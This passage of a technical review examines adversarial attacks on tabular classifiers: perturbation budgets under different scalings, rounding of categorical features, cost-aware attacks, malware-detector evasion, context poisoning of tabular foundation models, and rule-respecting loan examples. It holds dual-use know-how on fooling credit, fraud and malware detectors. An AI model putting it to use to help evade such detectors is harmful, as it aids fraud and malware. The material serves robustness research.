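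By default, TabPFNv2 and TabICL average predictions from several differently prepared copies of the table. Biloš and colleagues attribute this partly to sensitivity to column order. Djilani and colleagues simplified the models slightly by using one copy instead of four, which gave them better control over the attack. Accuracy on unaltered records hardly changed, but an adversarial record that exploits one column order may be less effective against the average of four.

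Against TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the borrowed-gradient attack of Nassiri and colleagues beat random noise by 35.1 percentage points at ε = 0.05 but by only 0.6 points at ε = 0.50. At the larger budget, random noise fooled the model almost as often as the attack did, so a high success rate there is not evidence that the gradient helped. On N-BaIoT, the attack's advantage instead grew from 0.1 points at ε = 0.05 to 51.4 points at ε = 0.50. TabPFN-2.5, a later version of TabPFN, was more vulnerable to the attack than to noise by up to 38.0 points on CIC-IDS2017 and 54.3 points on N-BaIoT.

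Foundation models can also be attacked without a gradient if the attacker can alter the context. Nassiri and colleagues marked 10 of 2,000 context rows with an unusual pattern of values and labelled them harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, malicious records with the same pattern then passed as harmless 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. Djilani and colleagues used the context as a defence, replacing context rows with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels. This raised robust accuracy on the loan table from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% without changing the model's weights.

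## What one perturbation budget means across features with different units

Every input of a photograph is the brightness of one colour at one point, on the same scale from 0 to 255. A change of 8 is about equally faint anywhere in the image, so a single ε is a sensible limit for every input. A hospital table might hold age, income and blood potassium, which have different units and ranges. Suppose ages run from 18 to 90 and potassium from 2.5 to 6.5 millimoles per litre. After min-max scaling, ε = 0.3 allows an attack to add almost 22 years to a 40-year-old's age and to raise a normal potassium level of 4.5 to 5.7, which is high enough to worry a doctor. The change in income that the same ε allows depends on the lowest and highest incomes in the table.

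### ε = 0.3 in dollars

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* lists summary statistics for about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. The median borrower earns $64,000 a year and the highest earner $8,706,582. In the raw data, ε = 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations under z-score scaling and 30% of the range under min-max scaling:

| Column | Standard deviation | Range | Limit, z-score | Limit, min-max | Min-max limit in standard deviations |
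|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $61,638 | $0 to $8,706,582 | $18,491 | $2,611,975 | 42 |
| Loan amount | $8,357 | $500 to $40,000 | $2,507 | $11,850 | 1.4 |
| Interest rate (%) | 4.47 | 5.32 to 30.99 | 1.34 | 7.70 | 1.7 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 18.02 | 0 to 9,999 | 5.4 | 3,000 | 166 |

At the same reported budget of ε = 0.3, an attack on z-scored features can raise the median borrower's income to about $82,500, which a pay rise could explain, while an attack on min-max-scaled features can raise it to about $2.68 million.

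The min-max limit depends only on the lowest and highest incomes in the table. Adding one borrower with an income of $20 million would raise it from $2.6 million to $6 million, while the z-score limit would rise only from $18,491 to about $20,800. The credit researchers removed implausible values before applying min-max scaling, so the dollar value of their ε depends on which values they considered implausible.

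Under min-max scaling, no single ε matches the z-score attack's limits on both income and interest rate. Reducing ε to about 0.002 would allow the same $18,491 change in income, but would let the interest rate change by only 0.05 percentage points.

The choice of scaling can also make the same model look more or less robust. Suppose two logistic regressions make identical predictions and give income the same effect per dollar, but one uses z-scores and the other uses min-max scaling. A full sign step on income shifts the second model's score 141 times as far as the first's, because the same budget allows a dollar change 141 times as large.

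### Measures to replace "looks the same"

A small perturbation norm is a reasonable proxy for imperceptibility in images, but not in a loan file, where a reader can check every value. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) give the example of a fraudster who changes a transaction from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone. They argue that there is no general way to tell whether such changes are imperceptible.

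In their 2024 study, He and colleagues proposed four numerical measures instead, where δ is again the list of changes:

- Proximity is the distance from the original record, in L2 or L∞.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed, which is the L0 count. Despite the name, a higher value means that more features changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
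- Sensitivity divides each numeric feature's change by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, ignoring signs.

Deviation is larger for changes that go against the usual correlation between features. Suppose loan amount and monthly instalment are z-scored and have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.3 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.31. Raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 gives 1.34, although the L2 and L∞ distances are the same.

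Sensitivity penalises large changes to features that hardly vary. If the standard deviation in the hospital table is 0.4 for potassium and 18 years for age, a min-max step of 0.3 moves potassium by 3 standard deviations and age by 1.2. The changed potassium value can therefore stand out, even though both features moved by the same amount in scaled units.

All four measures are substitutes for human judgement. He and colleagues calculated them from the altered records and did not test whether readers noticed the changes.

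### Attacks that spend the whole budget

FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, however small the gradient, unless clipping to the permitted range limits the move. Minimum-change attacks look for the nearest record that changes the prediction, with no fixed budget. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, computes the shortest L2 move to it, and repeats from the new point. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the distance from the original record plus a penalty that applies while the prediction is still correct.

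For the three-feature loan model, DeepFool's formula is δ = −s × w / ‖w‖², where w is the weight vector (−2, 3, −1). With s = 0.4, the formula changes the record by (+0.057, −0.086, +0.029), which has an L2 length of 0.107 and just reaches the boundary. FGSM with ε = 0.10 makes a change with an L2 length of 0.173.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) introduces LowProFool, an adaptation of DeepFool to tables. LowProFool multiplies each feature's change by the strength of that feature's correlation with the outcome before measuring the distance. Changes to strong predictors therefore count for more, which should push the attack towards fields that a reader is less likely to check. It handles only numeric features.

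He and colleagues compared these attacks on several tables in 2024, with ε = 0.3 for FGSM and PGD. These are the averages for a logistic regression that predicts diabetes from eight features:

| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | L2 distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C&W | 75.0% | 8.0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
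| LowProFool | 75.8% | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

C&W fooled the model as often as FGSM with a quarter of the L2 distance. FGSM's changes are therefore conspicuous partly because of the choice of ε, since it uses the full 0.3 even on a record where 0.1 would be enough. The number of changed features does not distinguish the attacks, because a tiny change counts the same as a large one. FGSM changed slightly fewer than eight features on average, probably because some values were already at the end of their range.

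DeepFool sometimes moved samples farther from the original than FGSM did. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, its average L2 distance against logistic regression was 1.70, compared with 1.53 for FGSM.

LowProFool did not reliably spare the important features. In one record that He and colleagues examined, it raised body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1 and glucose from 74 to 199, the highest values in the dataset. These two features have the largest weights in the model. LowProFool's weighting penalizes changes to important features but does not forbid them, and changes to the less important features may not move the score far enough.

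Minimum-change attacks also depend on feature scaling. For a linear model with min-max scaling, DeepFool's change to a feature, in raw units, is proportional to the square of that feature's range. If one extreme earner doubles the income range, the change to income quadruples relative to the changes to other features.

### TabAttackBench

TabAttackBench (He et al., 2025) ran five white-box attacks against four models on eleven tables. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W and BIM, an iterative version of FGSM that resembles PGD without the random start. The models were logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. The tables had 5 to 105 columns after one-hot encoding, and the benchmark min-max scaled all numeric features.

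He and colleagues tested values of ε up to 1 and noted where each attack's success rate levelled off. FGSM's levelled off at 0.07 on Higgs, a table of particle-physics measurements, but only at 1 for the plain neural network on Adult. The most common value was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD and 1 for DeepFool and C&W, so they adopted these as standard budgets for comparing how conspicuous the attacks were.

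| Measure | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed, numeric tables | about 80–100% | usually 17–80% | usually 50–74%, sometimes 0% |
| L2 distance, Adult | usually 0.64–1.96, up to 4.42 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Outliers, Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| Outliers, COMPAS (criminal records) | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |

He and colleagues concluded that DeepFool best balances being effective with being hard to notice, while the three L∞ attacks are effective but easy to notice. The broad contrast is plausible, but several of the detailed comparisons are unreliable.

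Some of the L2 distances published for PGD are too large for a standard L∞ budget of 0.3. With n features, that budget limits the L2 distance to 0.3√n, which is 0.67 for the five-feature table phoneme. PGD's reported average against logistic regression on that table is 1.27. On the breast cancer table, the limit is 1.64, but PGD's average against FT-Transformer is 2.11, six times BIM's 0.34. This gap probably reflects a tenfold difference in ε, since PGD levelled off there at a budget of 1 and BIM at 0.1, and the distances fit those values. He and colleagues attribute the gap to the way PGD searches.

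He and colleagues also conclude that, on two tables of wine measurements, DeepFool needs much larger budgets than the L∞ attacks, but DeepFool measures distance in L2. These tables have 11 features, so an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.99, about the same as DeepFool's standard budget of 1.

The outlier rate is also hard to interpret. It is the share of altered records whose Mahalanobis distance from the original exceeds a threshold, but that threshold is designed for distances from the average record. If two features follow a normal distribution and the threshold marks the outermost 5% of records, about 22% of randomly chosen pairs of genuine records are further apart than the threshold. This percentage grows with the number of features. A high outlier rate means the attack changed many records a lot, but the altered records might still look like other people's genuine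 records.

Some of C&W's good scores come from attacks that left the record unchanged. Against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset, C&W changed 0% of the features and its average distance was zero. An unchanged record scores perfectly on inconspicuousness, so these measures are meaningful only alongside the success rate.

BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer on the breast cancer dataset fell from about 35% to nearly zero as ε rose. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed drops like this, so the steps had probably been too long.

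### Choosing ε by the damage it does

The credit-scoring researchers chose ε by testing how much damage each value caused. They measured the damage with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| ε | AUC under FGSM | AUC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
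| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The researchers chose a perturbation budget of 0.1 for both FGSM and Auto-PGD because it degraded the model noticeably without making it collapse. DeepFool needed no budget. The researchers used the same criterion to set the amount of random corruption in a further test.

This procedure makes attacks comparable on one model, but it does not show that an applicant could make the changes. It would set a larger ε for a more robust model, even though the applicants and their documents are the same. The researchers addressed plausibility separately with a mutability mask, which let the gradient attacks alter only income, debt-to-income ratio and two measures of revolving credit. With the mask, FGSM lowered the AUC of logistic regression only from 0.904 to 0.862.

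DeepFool also did more damage when measured by the share of defaults the same model caught, which fell from 75.8% on unaltered records to 65.0% under FGSM and 56.2% under DeepFool. FGSM had to stay within 0.1 and DeepFool did not, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method searches better.

### A budget for each feature

An evaluator can set each feature's limit directly instead of letting the scaling determine it, for instance by allowing changes of up to 5,000 euros for income, 2,000 euros for debt and none for date of birth. The step size then has to vary in the same proportions, so that every feature can reach its limit in the available steps.

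*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford et al., 2021) replaces the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, with one weight per feature, each feature can change by at most ε divided by its weight. With ε = 0.1, a weight of 2 allows a change of 0.05 and a weight of 0.5 allows 0.2. Ω can also be chosen to make ‖Ωδ‖ a Mahalanobis distance, which allows larger changes when they follow the correlations in the data.

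Erdemir and colleagues gave larger budgets to features that correlate strongly with the outcome, because they wanted to train models to withstand attackers who target the most influential features. LowProFool instead penalizes changes to those features more heavily, because it is designed to avoid attracting a reader's attention.

They tested their approach on malware, credit and spam data, using attacks developed by other researchers. Models trained with non-uniform perturbations resisted these attacks better than models trained with a uniform budget of the same average L2 size. For Windows malware, the attacks added bytes to real files and affected only three groups of features. Training against changes to those groups alone usually worked best, so knowing what attackers can do helped more than a general statistical rule. These results are about training a defence and do not show which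 budget makes the strongest attack.

### Budgets in money and effort

Kireev and colleagues propose measuring the budget by the attacker's cost. They add up the costs of the individual changes to a record, and raising a feature can cost a different amount than lowering it. An L∞ budget can't express this total because it limits only the size of the largest change, regardless of how many features change.

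Suppose forged payslips cost the loan applicant 400 euros for every 10,000 euros of extra income, while debt falls only if the applicant repays it. FGSM with ε = 0.10 adds 10,000 euros of income for 400 euros, but it also cuts debt by 5,000 euros, which costs 5,000 euros, and adds three years as a customer, which the applicant cannot buy. For 1,000 euros, the applicant could instead raise the stated income from 40,000 to 65,000 euros. The score s then falls from 0.4 to −0.1, and the model predicts repayment. This cheaper attack changes income by 0.25 in scaled units, so an L∞ budget of 0.10 excludes it.

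The budget can also vary with what the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster who wants at least $500 of profit will spend up to $1,500 on a transaction worth $2,000, and nothing on one worth $200. Training a model against a single cost limit can miss this difference. On home-loan data, Kireev and colleagues found that such training gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers, and that one setting increased their profit.

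Their attack does not need gradients. It changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that most raises the model's score for the desired class per dollar. On card transactions, it fooled TabNet more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD adapted to costs, even when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. The attack's changes cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. But the attacker could alter only card type, email domain and device type. These features are all categorical, which may explain part of PGD's disadvantage.

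The main difficulty is setting a price for each feature change. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on what the attacker pays, since a model that withstands an attack at a low price also withstands it at a higher one. But if the defender sets the prices too high, the test misses attacks that criminals can afford.

### When nobody reads the record

All the measures of conspicuousness assume that someone might notice the change. Kireev and colleagues object that a fraudster who raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 still succeeds if the detector lets it through, however obvious the change is. Many systems approve loans or payments without a person reading the record. In such systems, a large ε is not unrealistic in itself, and an evaluation restricted to subtle changes would miss attacks that work.

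Where people or software do check records, Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from being caught from the attacker's gain. If detection would cost a fraudster $3,000 and has a 10% chance, the attack is worth $300 less. The size of this deduction depends on which checks the organisation runs. A simple automated range check would reject the median borrower's $2.68 million income. The $82,500 income would pass that check, but might fail if the lender asked for a payslip.

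## Categorical and count features

A continuous feature such as income can change by any amount, but a count of missed payments must be a whole number, and housing status must be one of the options on the form. A standard gradient attack doesn't enforce these restrictions, so it may change 2 missed payments to 2.3. Submitting 2.3 would make the record impossible, while rounding it back to 2 would undo the change and may restore the original prediction.

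### The smallest change that survives rounding

Suppose a feature's neighbouring values are s apart in the scaled units. Rounding restores the original value unless the change exceeds s/2, so an attack with an L∞ budget of ε can alter the feature only if ε is greater than s/2.

- A feature with three levels at 0, 0.5 and 1 has s = 0.5, so ε must exceed 0.25.
- A count with range R has s = 1/R after min-max scaling, so ε must exceed 1/(2R). If missed payments run from 0 to 20, the threshold is 0.025.
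- A one-hot category changes when another column overtakes the active one. The attack can turn renting, (1, 0, 0), into (1 − ε, ε, 0) at most, so owning wins only if ε exceeds 0.5.

He and colleagues (2024) ran FGSM and PGD with a budget of ε = 0.3. At that budget, an attack can move a tenant encoded as (1, 0, 0) no further than (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which rounds back to renting when the highest column is chosen. The model may still change its prediction in response to the unrounded fractions, so a success rate measured before rounding can include applicants with impossible values, such as 70% renting.

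Rounding can also take a record outside the budget. An attack with ε = 0.6 can make the value in the owning column exceed the value in the renting column, but rounding then changes both columns by 1. For the rounded record to stay within the L∞ budget, ε must be at least s, which is twice the threshold.

In L2, a category swap has size √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, while moving income from the lowest to the highest value in the table has size only 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) argues that this imbalance forces attacks either to severely restrict changes to categories or to allow disproportionately large perturbations. An L2 budget of 1.5 is just enough for one swap, but it also lets an attack move income across its whole range instead.

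Scaling matters for counts as much as it does for income. The raw Lending Club data in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* include two counts with similar ranges but very different standard deviations:

| Column | Range | Standard deviation | Threshold for ε, min-max | Threshold for ε, z-score | Largest change at ε = 0.3, min-max | Largest change at ε = 0.3, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
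| Open credit lines | 0 to 90 | 5.13 | 0.006 | 0.097 | 27 | 2 |
| Public records, such as bankruptcies | 0 to 86 | 0.53 | 0.006 | 0.94 | 26 | 0 |

With the same ε of 0.3, an attack can add 26 public records if the count is min-max scaled, but none if it is z-scored. If the analyst also z-scores the one-hot columns, ε must be greater than 1 to change a category, because a column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

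Replacing categories with numerical codes lowers the perturbation budget needed to change a category. The credit researchers coded 35 loan sub-grades as 1 to 35, which gives a spacing of 1/34 after min-max scaling, so an ε of 0.1 can move a loan three sub-grades. This is reasonable for grades, which have an order. With housing status coded as 1, 2 and 3, a small budget would allow a move from 1 to 2 but not from 1 to 3, only because of the numbering.

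### When the attack rounds

An iterative attack can round after every step or only at the end. Suppose the applicant has missed two payments, so the scaled value is 0.10 and the neighbouring values are 0.05 and 0.15. If the attack takes a step of 0.01 and then rounds, 0.11 becomes 0.10 again. Every later step starts from the same value, so the count never changes. To change the count, an attack that rounds after every step needs a step size α greater than s/2, half the gap between neighbouring values, which is 0.025 here. A step of 0.03 takes the value to 0.13, which rounds up to 0.15, so the attack effectively moves in steps of 0.05.

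If the attack rounds only at the end, small steps can accumulate. Ten steps of 0.01 take the value from 0.10 to 0.20, or four missed payments, if the budget allows it. Starting from the original record, the rounded value can change only if both ε and the total travel αT exceed s/2. The credit researchers ran PGD with 40 steps of 0.01, a total travel of 0.40, which could not have changed a one-hot category even with an ε of 1, because s/2 is 0.50 for a one-hot feature.

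In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked features that can only be 0 or 1. They chose 50 steps of 0.02, which are small enough to follow the gradient but add up to 1, so that rounding would not suppress the changes.

If the attack rounds only at the end, it computes most of its gradients at impossible records. It may also stop at a record that the model misclassifies with 2.4 missed payments but not with 2, so success should be measured on the rounded record. Rounding makes little difference for a count with a wide range, such as the number of open credit lines, where it shifts the scaled value by at most 0.006. It matters much more for categories and for features with only a few levels.

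### Estimating a swap from the gradient

An attack can avoid fractions by considering only complete swaps. The gradient contains a slope for every one-hot column, including those that hold 0. Replacing category a with category b lowers one column by 1 and raises another by 1, so the linear estimate of the change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ g_b − g_a

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to choose which characters to replace in a text. One forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every possible replacement, whereas computing the exact losses takes a forward pass for each replacement.

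Suppose the slopes for an applicant who rents are 0.20 for renting, 0.50 for owning and 0.10 for living with family. Swapping to owning would change the loss by an estimated +0.30, and swapping to living with family by an estimated −0.10. A sign step would still raise all three columns, because all three slopes are positive.

The estimate can be wrong because a slope describes the loss only near the current record, and a swap moves far from it. Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from renting to owning changes the loss by 0.3t − 0.5t². The slope at the start is 0.3, so the estimated change for the full swap is +0.30, but the actual change is −0.20. The loss peaks at t = 0.3, where the applicant is 70% renting and 30% owning. PGD with ε = 0.3 could find this peak, but rounding would then restore the original category. The training data contain only complete categories, so they don't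 determine how the network behaves between them.

An attacker can guard against this by shortlisting candidates with the estimate and then computing the exact loss for each one. In many tables, the shortlist is unnecessary. The eight categorical features of the Adult census data fill 99 columns, so each record has only 91 possible single swaps, and a model can evaluate them all in one batch. A text of 200 characters from an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, so the estimate is much more useful there.

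Combinations of swaps are harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each replacement and used a beam search, which keeps several promising sequences at once. They let the attack change up to 10% of the characters in a news item, and it changed 4.18% on average to make a classifier choose the wrong topic. It did much worse on film reviews when they allowed only replacement words of similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, it fooled the model on 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly, since even a good estimate of each swap's effect helps little when few swaps are allowed.

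In a table with both categorical and numeric features, the attack also has to compare category swaps with numeric changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the estimated gain from N swaps by √(2N), the L2 length of the combined change. By the same rule, one swap with an estimated gain of 0.30 yields 0.21 per unit of distance, so changing a numeric feature with a slope of 0.25 would be better.

### Freezing the categorical columns

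The simplest remedy is not to perturb categorical features. The credit researchers used a mutability mask to set the gradient of the categorical columns to zero, so their gradient attacks never produced a fractional category.

A test that freezes the categories ignores any attack that changes them. An applicant can easily lie about the purpose of a loan, and the researchers listed loan purpose and postcode among the fields an applicant could manipulate. Their random-noise attack changed these two fields, replacing one valid category with another, and also moved some numeric values to their minimum or maximum. It lowered the AUC of logistic regression to 0.861, compared with 0.862 under FGSM and PGD. The experiment does not separate the effect of the categories from that of the extreme numbers, but it shows that a gradient attack with frozen categories need not be the worst case. However,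 the gradient attacks hid more defaults. The model caught 73.7% of defaults under random noise but only 65.0% under FGSM.

In some applications, such as the card-fraud experiment by Kireev and colleagues, freezing the categories would leave nothing to attack.

### Rounding methods from malware detection

Malware detectors often describe a program by a long list of binary features. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 22,761, each recording whether a Windows program calls a particular system function. Their attacks could add calls but not remove them, so that the malware would still work. They compared four ways to produce binary changes:

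- Deterministic rounding runs repeated FGSM steps and then sets every feature above 0.5 to 1.
- Randomized rounding does the same but draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature.
- Bit gradient ascent changes every feature whose slope is at least the length of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of features, and repeats this at each step.
- Bit coordinate ascent changes only the feature with the steepest useful slope at each step.

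The undefended network missed 8.1% of the malware before the attack, 99.7% under each of the first three methods, and 41.7% under bit coordinate ascent. The comparison is uneven because bit coordinate ascent could change at most 50 features in its 50 steps, while the other methods had no such limit. Rounding mattered more on a network trained against deterministic rounding, where 6.4% of the malware evaded detection with deterministic rounding and 21.1% with randomized rounding.

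*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) also reports that the rounding scheme made little difference to repeated FGSM. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found large differences when they tested two other attacks on Android malware. Their own method, prioritized rounding, starts from the original program and ranks the features by how far the continuous attack moved them. It then changes them fully, one at a time, until the detector is fooled. The table shows the percentage of malware that evaded detection with this method and with the better of deterministic and randomized rounding:

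| Detector | C&W, prioritized | C&W, next best | σ-zero, prioritized | σ-zero, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 100 | 49.45 | 100 | 94.88 |
| Trained on rounded FGSM examples | 68.36 | 26.10 | 85.95 | 78.64 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 65.37 | 37.18 | 92.56 | 81.31 |
| PAD-SMA (adversarial training plus a detector of altered inputs) | 36.82 | 8.25 | 79.64 | 69.91 |

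The results are compatible because the attacks differ in how many fractional values they leave to be rounded. Fifty sign steps of 0.02 can move a feature all the way to 0 or 1. C&W minimises the L2 distance, which stays small when many features change slightly. Moving 100 features by 0.1 each gives the same L2 distance as moving one feature by 1. Rounding at a threshold of 0.5 removes all 100 changes, whereas prioritized rounding turns as many of them as necessary into full changes. The σ-zero attack minimises the number of altered features, so it leaves fewer fractional values and depends less on the rounding method.

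Prioritized rounding requires a model evaluation after every change, and the final record can be much further from the original than the continuous attack's output was. The method also treats features as independent, but in a one-hot group, switching on a new category requires switching off the old one.

### Continuous relaxations

A relaxation replaces the discrete problem with a continuous one, then converts the solution back to discrete values. For housing status, the attack can optimise three unrestricted scores and convert them into probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These always add up to 1, unlike the columns after a sign step. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe two attacks of this general kind. PCAA treats the change to a category as a probability distribution and estimates the average gradient over it. The other, by Nandy and colleagues, relaxes the one-hot columns and minimises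 a loss that includes the number of edits and the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Penalising entropy pushes the probabilities towards a single category, so the final conversion changes them less. The extra terms need weights, and a poor choice can weaken the attack.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi relaxed the distance measure instead. Their σ-binary attack replaces the number of changed features with the sum of δ² / (δ² + σ) over all features. With σ = 0.01, a full change counts as 0.99, a change of 0.1 as 0.5 and a change of 0.01 as 0.01. This sum approximates the count but has a usable gradient. Against PAD-SMA, σ-binary with prioritized rounding succeeded on 94.56% of the malware, whereas 15 gradient attacks in earlier tests had succeeded on less than 16.55%. The new distance measure probably explains only part of this increase, because an L2 version of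 PGD with prioritized rounding, tuned settings and 10,000 iterations reached 79.90% in the same study.

He, Stevens and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of continuous numbers and then reconstructs it. Their attack changes these numbers instead of the record itself, and the decoder returns one complete category per feature. On six datasets, the altered records were outliers much less often than those made by FGSM and PGD. The method needs enough data to train the autoencoder, and a poor reconstruction can change fields before the attack starts. A budget on the compressed numbers also doesn't directly limit how many fields change.

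In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) converted categories into floating-point numbers so that a single gradient-based perturbation could cover every feature, and reported success rates of up to 100%. They used a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training so that it later responds to a hidden pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence of how easily the same encoding would let an attacker fool a model trained on clean data.

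### Searching over valid categories

Search methods try whole categories, so they need no rounding. A greedy search makes the most damaging swap, then looks for the next one. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe OMPGS, which uses gradients to pick the most influential feature and a greedy search to choose its new value. Its successor, FEAT, treats the choice of feature as a bandit problem, dividing its attempts between features that have worked well and those it has tried less often.

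A greedy search can miss two swaps that only work together. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since eight features with ten categories each have 100 million combinations. An evolutionary search keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and retains the best. CoEvA2, an early version for credit scoring, balanced four objectives with weights the user had to set by hand. MoEvA, the search that CAA runs after its gradient attack fails, balances its objectives automatically.

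Evolutionary search needs many model evaluations and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. It can still be worth using. In CAA, it found many loan records that fooled TabTransformer after the gradient attack had failed on them.

### Black-box attacks with and without tabular constraints

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured what happens when attacks ignore the structure of a table. They trained CatBoost, a decision-tree method, to recognise network attacks from two numeric features and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). They then ran black-box adversarial attacks on 1,000 records. The unconstrained versions treated every column as a plain number. The constrained versions rounded whole-number features and kept only the highest column in each one-hot group, but only after the attack had finished.

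| Attack | Predictions changed, unconstrained | Predictions changed, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, which also uses only predicted labels | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | not applicable | 89.2% |

The unconstrained HopSkipJump attack produced values as high as 247,739 in the State feature's one-hot columns, which should contain only zeros and ones. The 1,000 records had more than 8,000 active states in total, instead of 1,000. One plausible cause is that the attack applied a single range to every column, as it would to pixels, so the range of a byte count also applied to State. In the constrained version, every altered record had exactly one state.

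Silva and colleagues calculated an adjusted rate, which gives less weight to records that are invalid or far from the original. It reduced HopSkipJump's 81.8% to 0.12% and left the constrained 42.9% unchanged. An attack can still change a record's protocol and state, both categorical features, without a significant penalty. The constraints also check each feature separately, so they do not rule out a protocol and a state that never occur together.

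A2PM changed 89.2% of the predictions using category combinations drawn from the data, so rounding at the end had missed many adversarial records, and the drop from 81.8% to 42.9% does not mean that the model withstands most valid attacks. On the study's robustness scale of 0 to 100, the model's worst-case score was 73 with the unconstrained attacks, whose invalid records hardly counted, and 13 with the constrained attacks and A2PM.

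Silva and colleagues did not test gradient attacks. They left out C&W, the only one in their toolkit, because CatBoost provides no gradients. On a neural network trained on the same data, FGSM or PGD would fail in a different way. With ε = 0.3 on unscaled one-hot columns, every State value would stay between −0.3 and 1.3, and choosing the column with the highest value would restore the original state in every record.

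## Correlated features and rules between them

Some columns in a table only tend to agree, while others must agree because a rule connects them. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of bank customers that contains both kinds. If the bank did not contact a customer during its previous campaign, the outcome of that campaign has to be "unknown", and every record complies. Another of the paper's rules requires students to be single and no older than 35. This holds for 99.8% of records, but a married student of 40 could still exist.

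### A sign step across two correlated features

Suppose a loan table lists gross and net salary, both z-scored, with a correlation of 0.98. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, and their sum has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.98) = 1.99. An attack with ε = 0.3 that raises gross salary and lowers net salary shifts the difference by 0.6, or three standard deviations. An attack that raises both shifts the sum by 0.6, or 0.3 standard deviations. For an average applicant, the first attack produces a gap between the scores that only about one genuine record in 370 matches or exceeds, while the second keeps the record near the middle of the data.

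The sign step does not favor moving the two salaries together. Its direction depends on the model's slopes, and as in the copied-column example, a model can give two nearly identical features weights of opposite sign. The step then moves the salaries in opposite directions. A consistent change becomes less likely with more columns, because ten correlated features allow 1,024 combinations of signs and only two move all ten features together.

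An attack can account for correlations by measuring its budget as a Mahalanobis distance. C-IFGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, instead multiplies the gradient by a matrix of zeros and ones, which blocks some changes to preserve the correlations. These methods make the altered records more plausible, but a record that follows the correlations can still break a rule.

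### One loan and its instalment formula

The monthly instalment on a loan depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months T:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^T / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly rate of r = 0.01 and an instalment of $332.14. The standard deviation of loan amounts in the Lending Club data is $8,357. Suppose it is $250 for instalments. Large loans usually have large instalments, so raising both by 0.1 standard deviations follows the correlation. The amount becomes $10,836 and the instalment $357.14, but the formula requires $359.90 at the same rate and term. The record looks ordinary, but a simple check would reject it because the instalment is $2.76 too low.

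Now suppose the slopes of the loss, per standard deviation, are 0.1 for the amount, −0.2 for the rate and −0.5 for the instalment. A sign step with ε = 0.1 raises the amount and lowers the other two:

| Field | Original | After the sign step | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $10,836 | $10,836 |
| Yearly rate | 12.00% | 11.55% | 11.55% |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
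| Instalment | $332.14 | $307.14 | $357.59 |
| Estimated change in loss | – | +0.08 | −0.02 |

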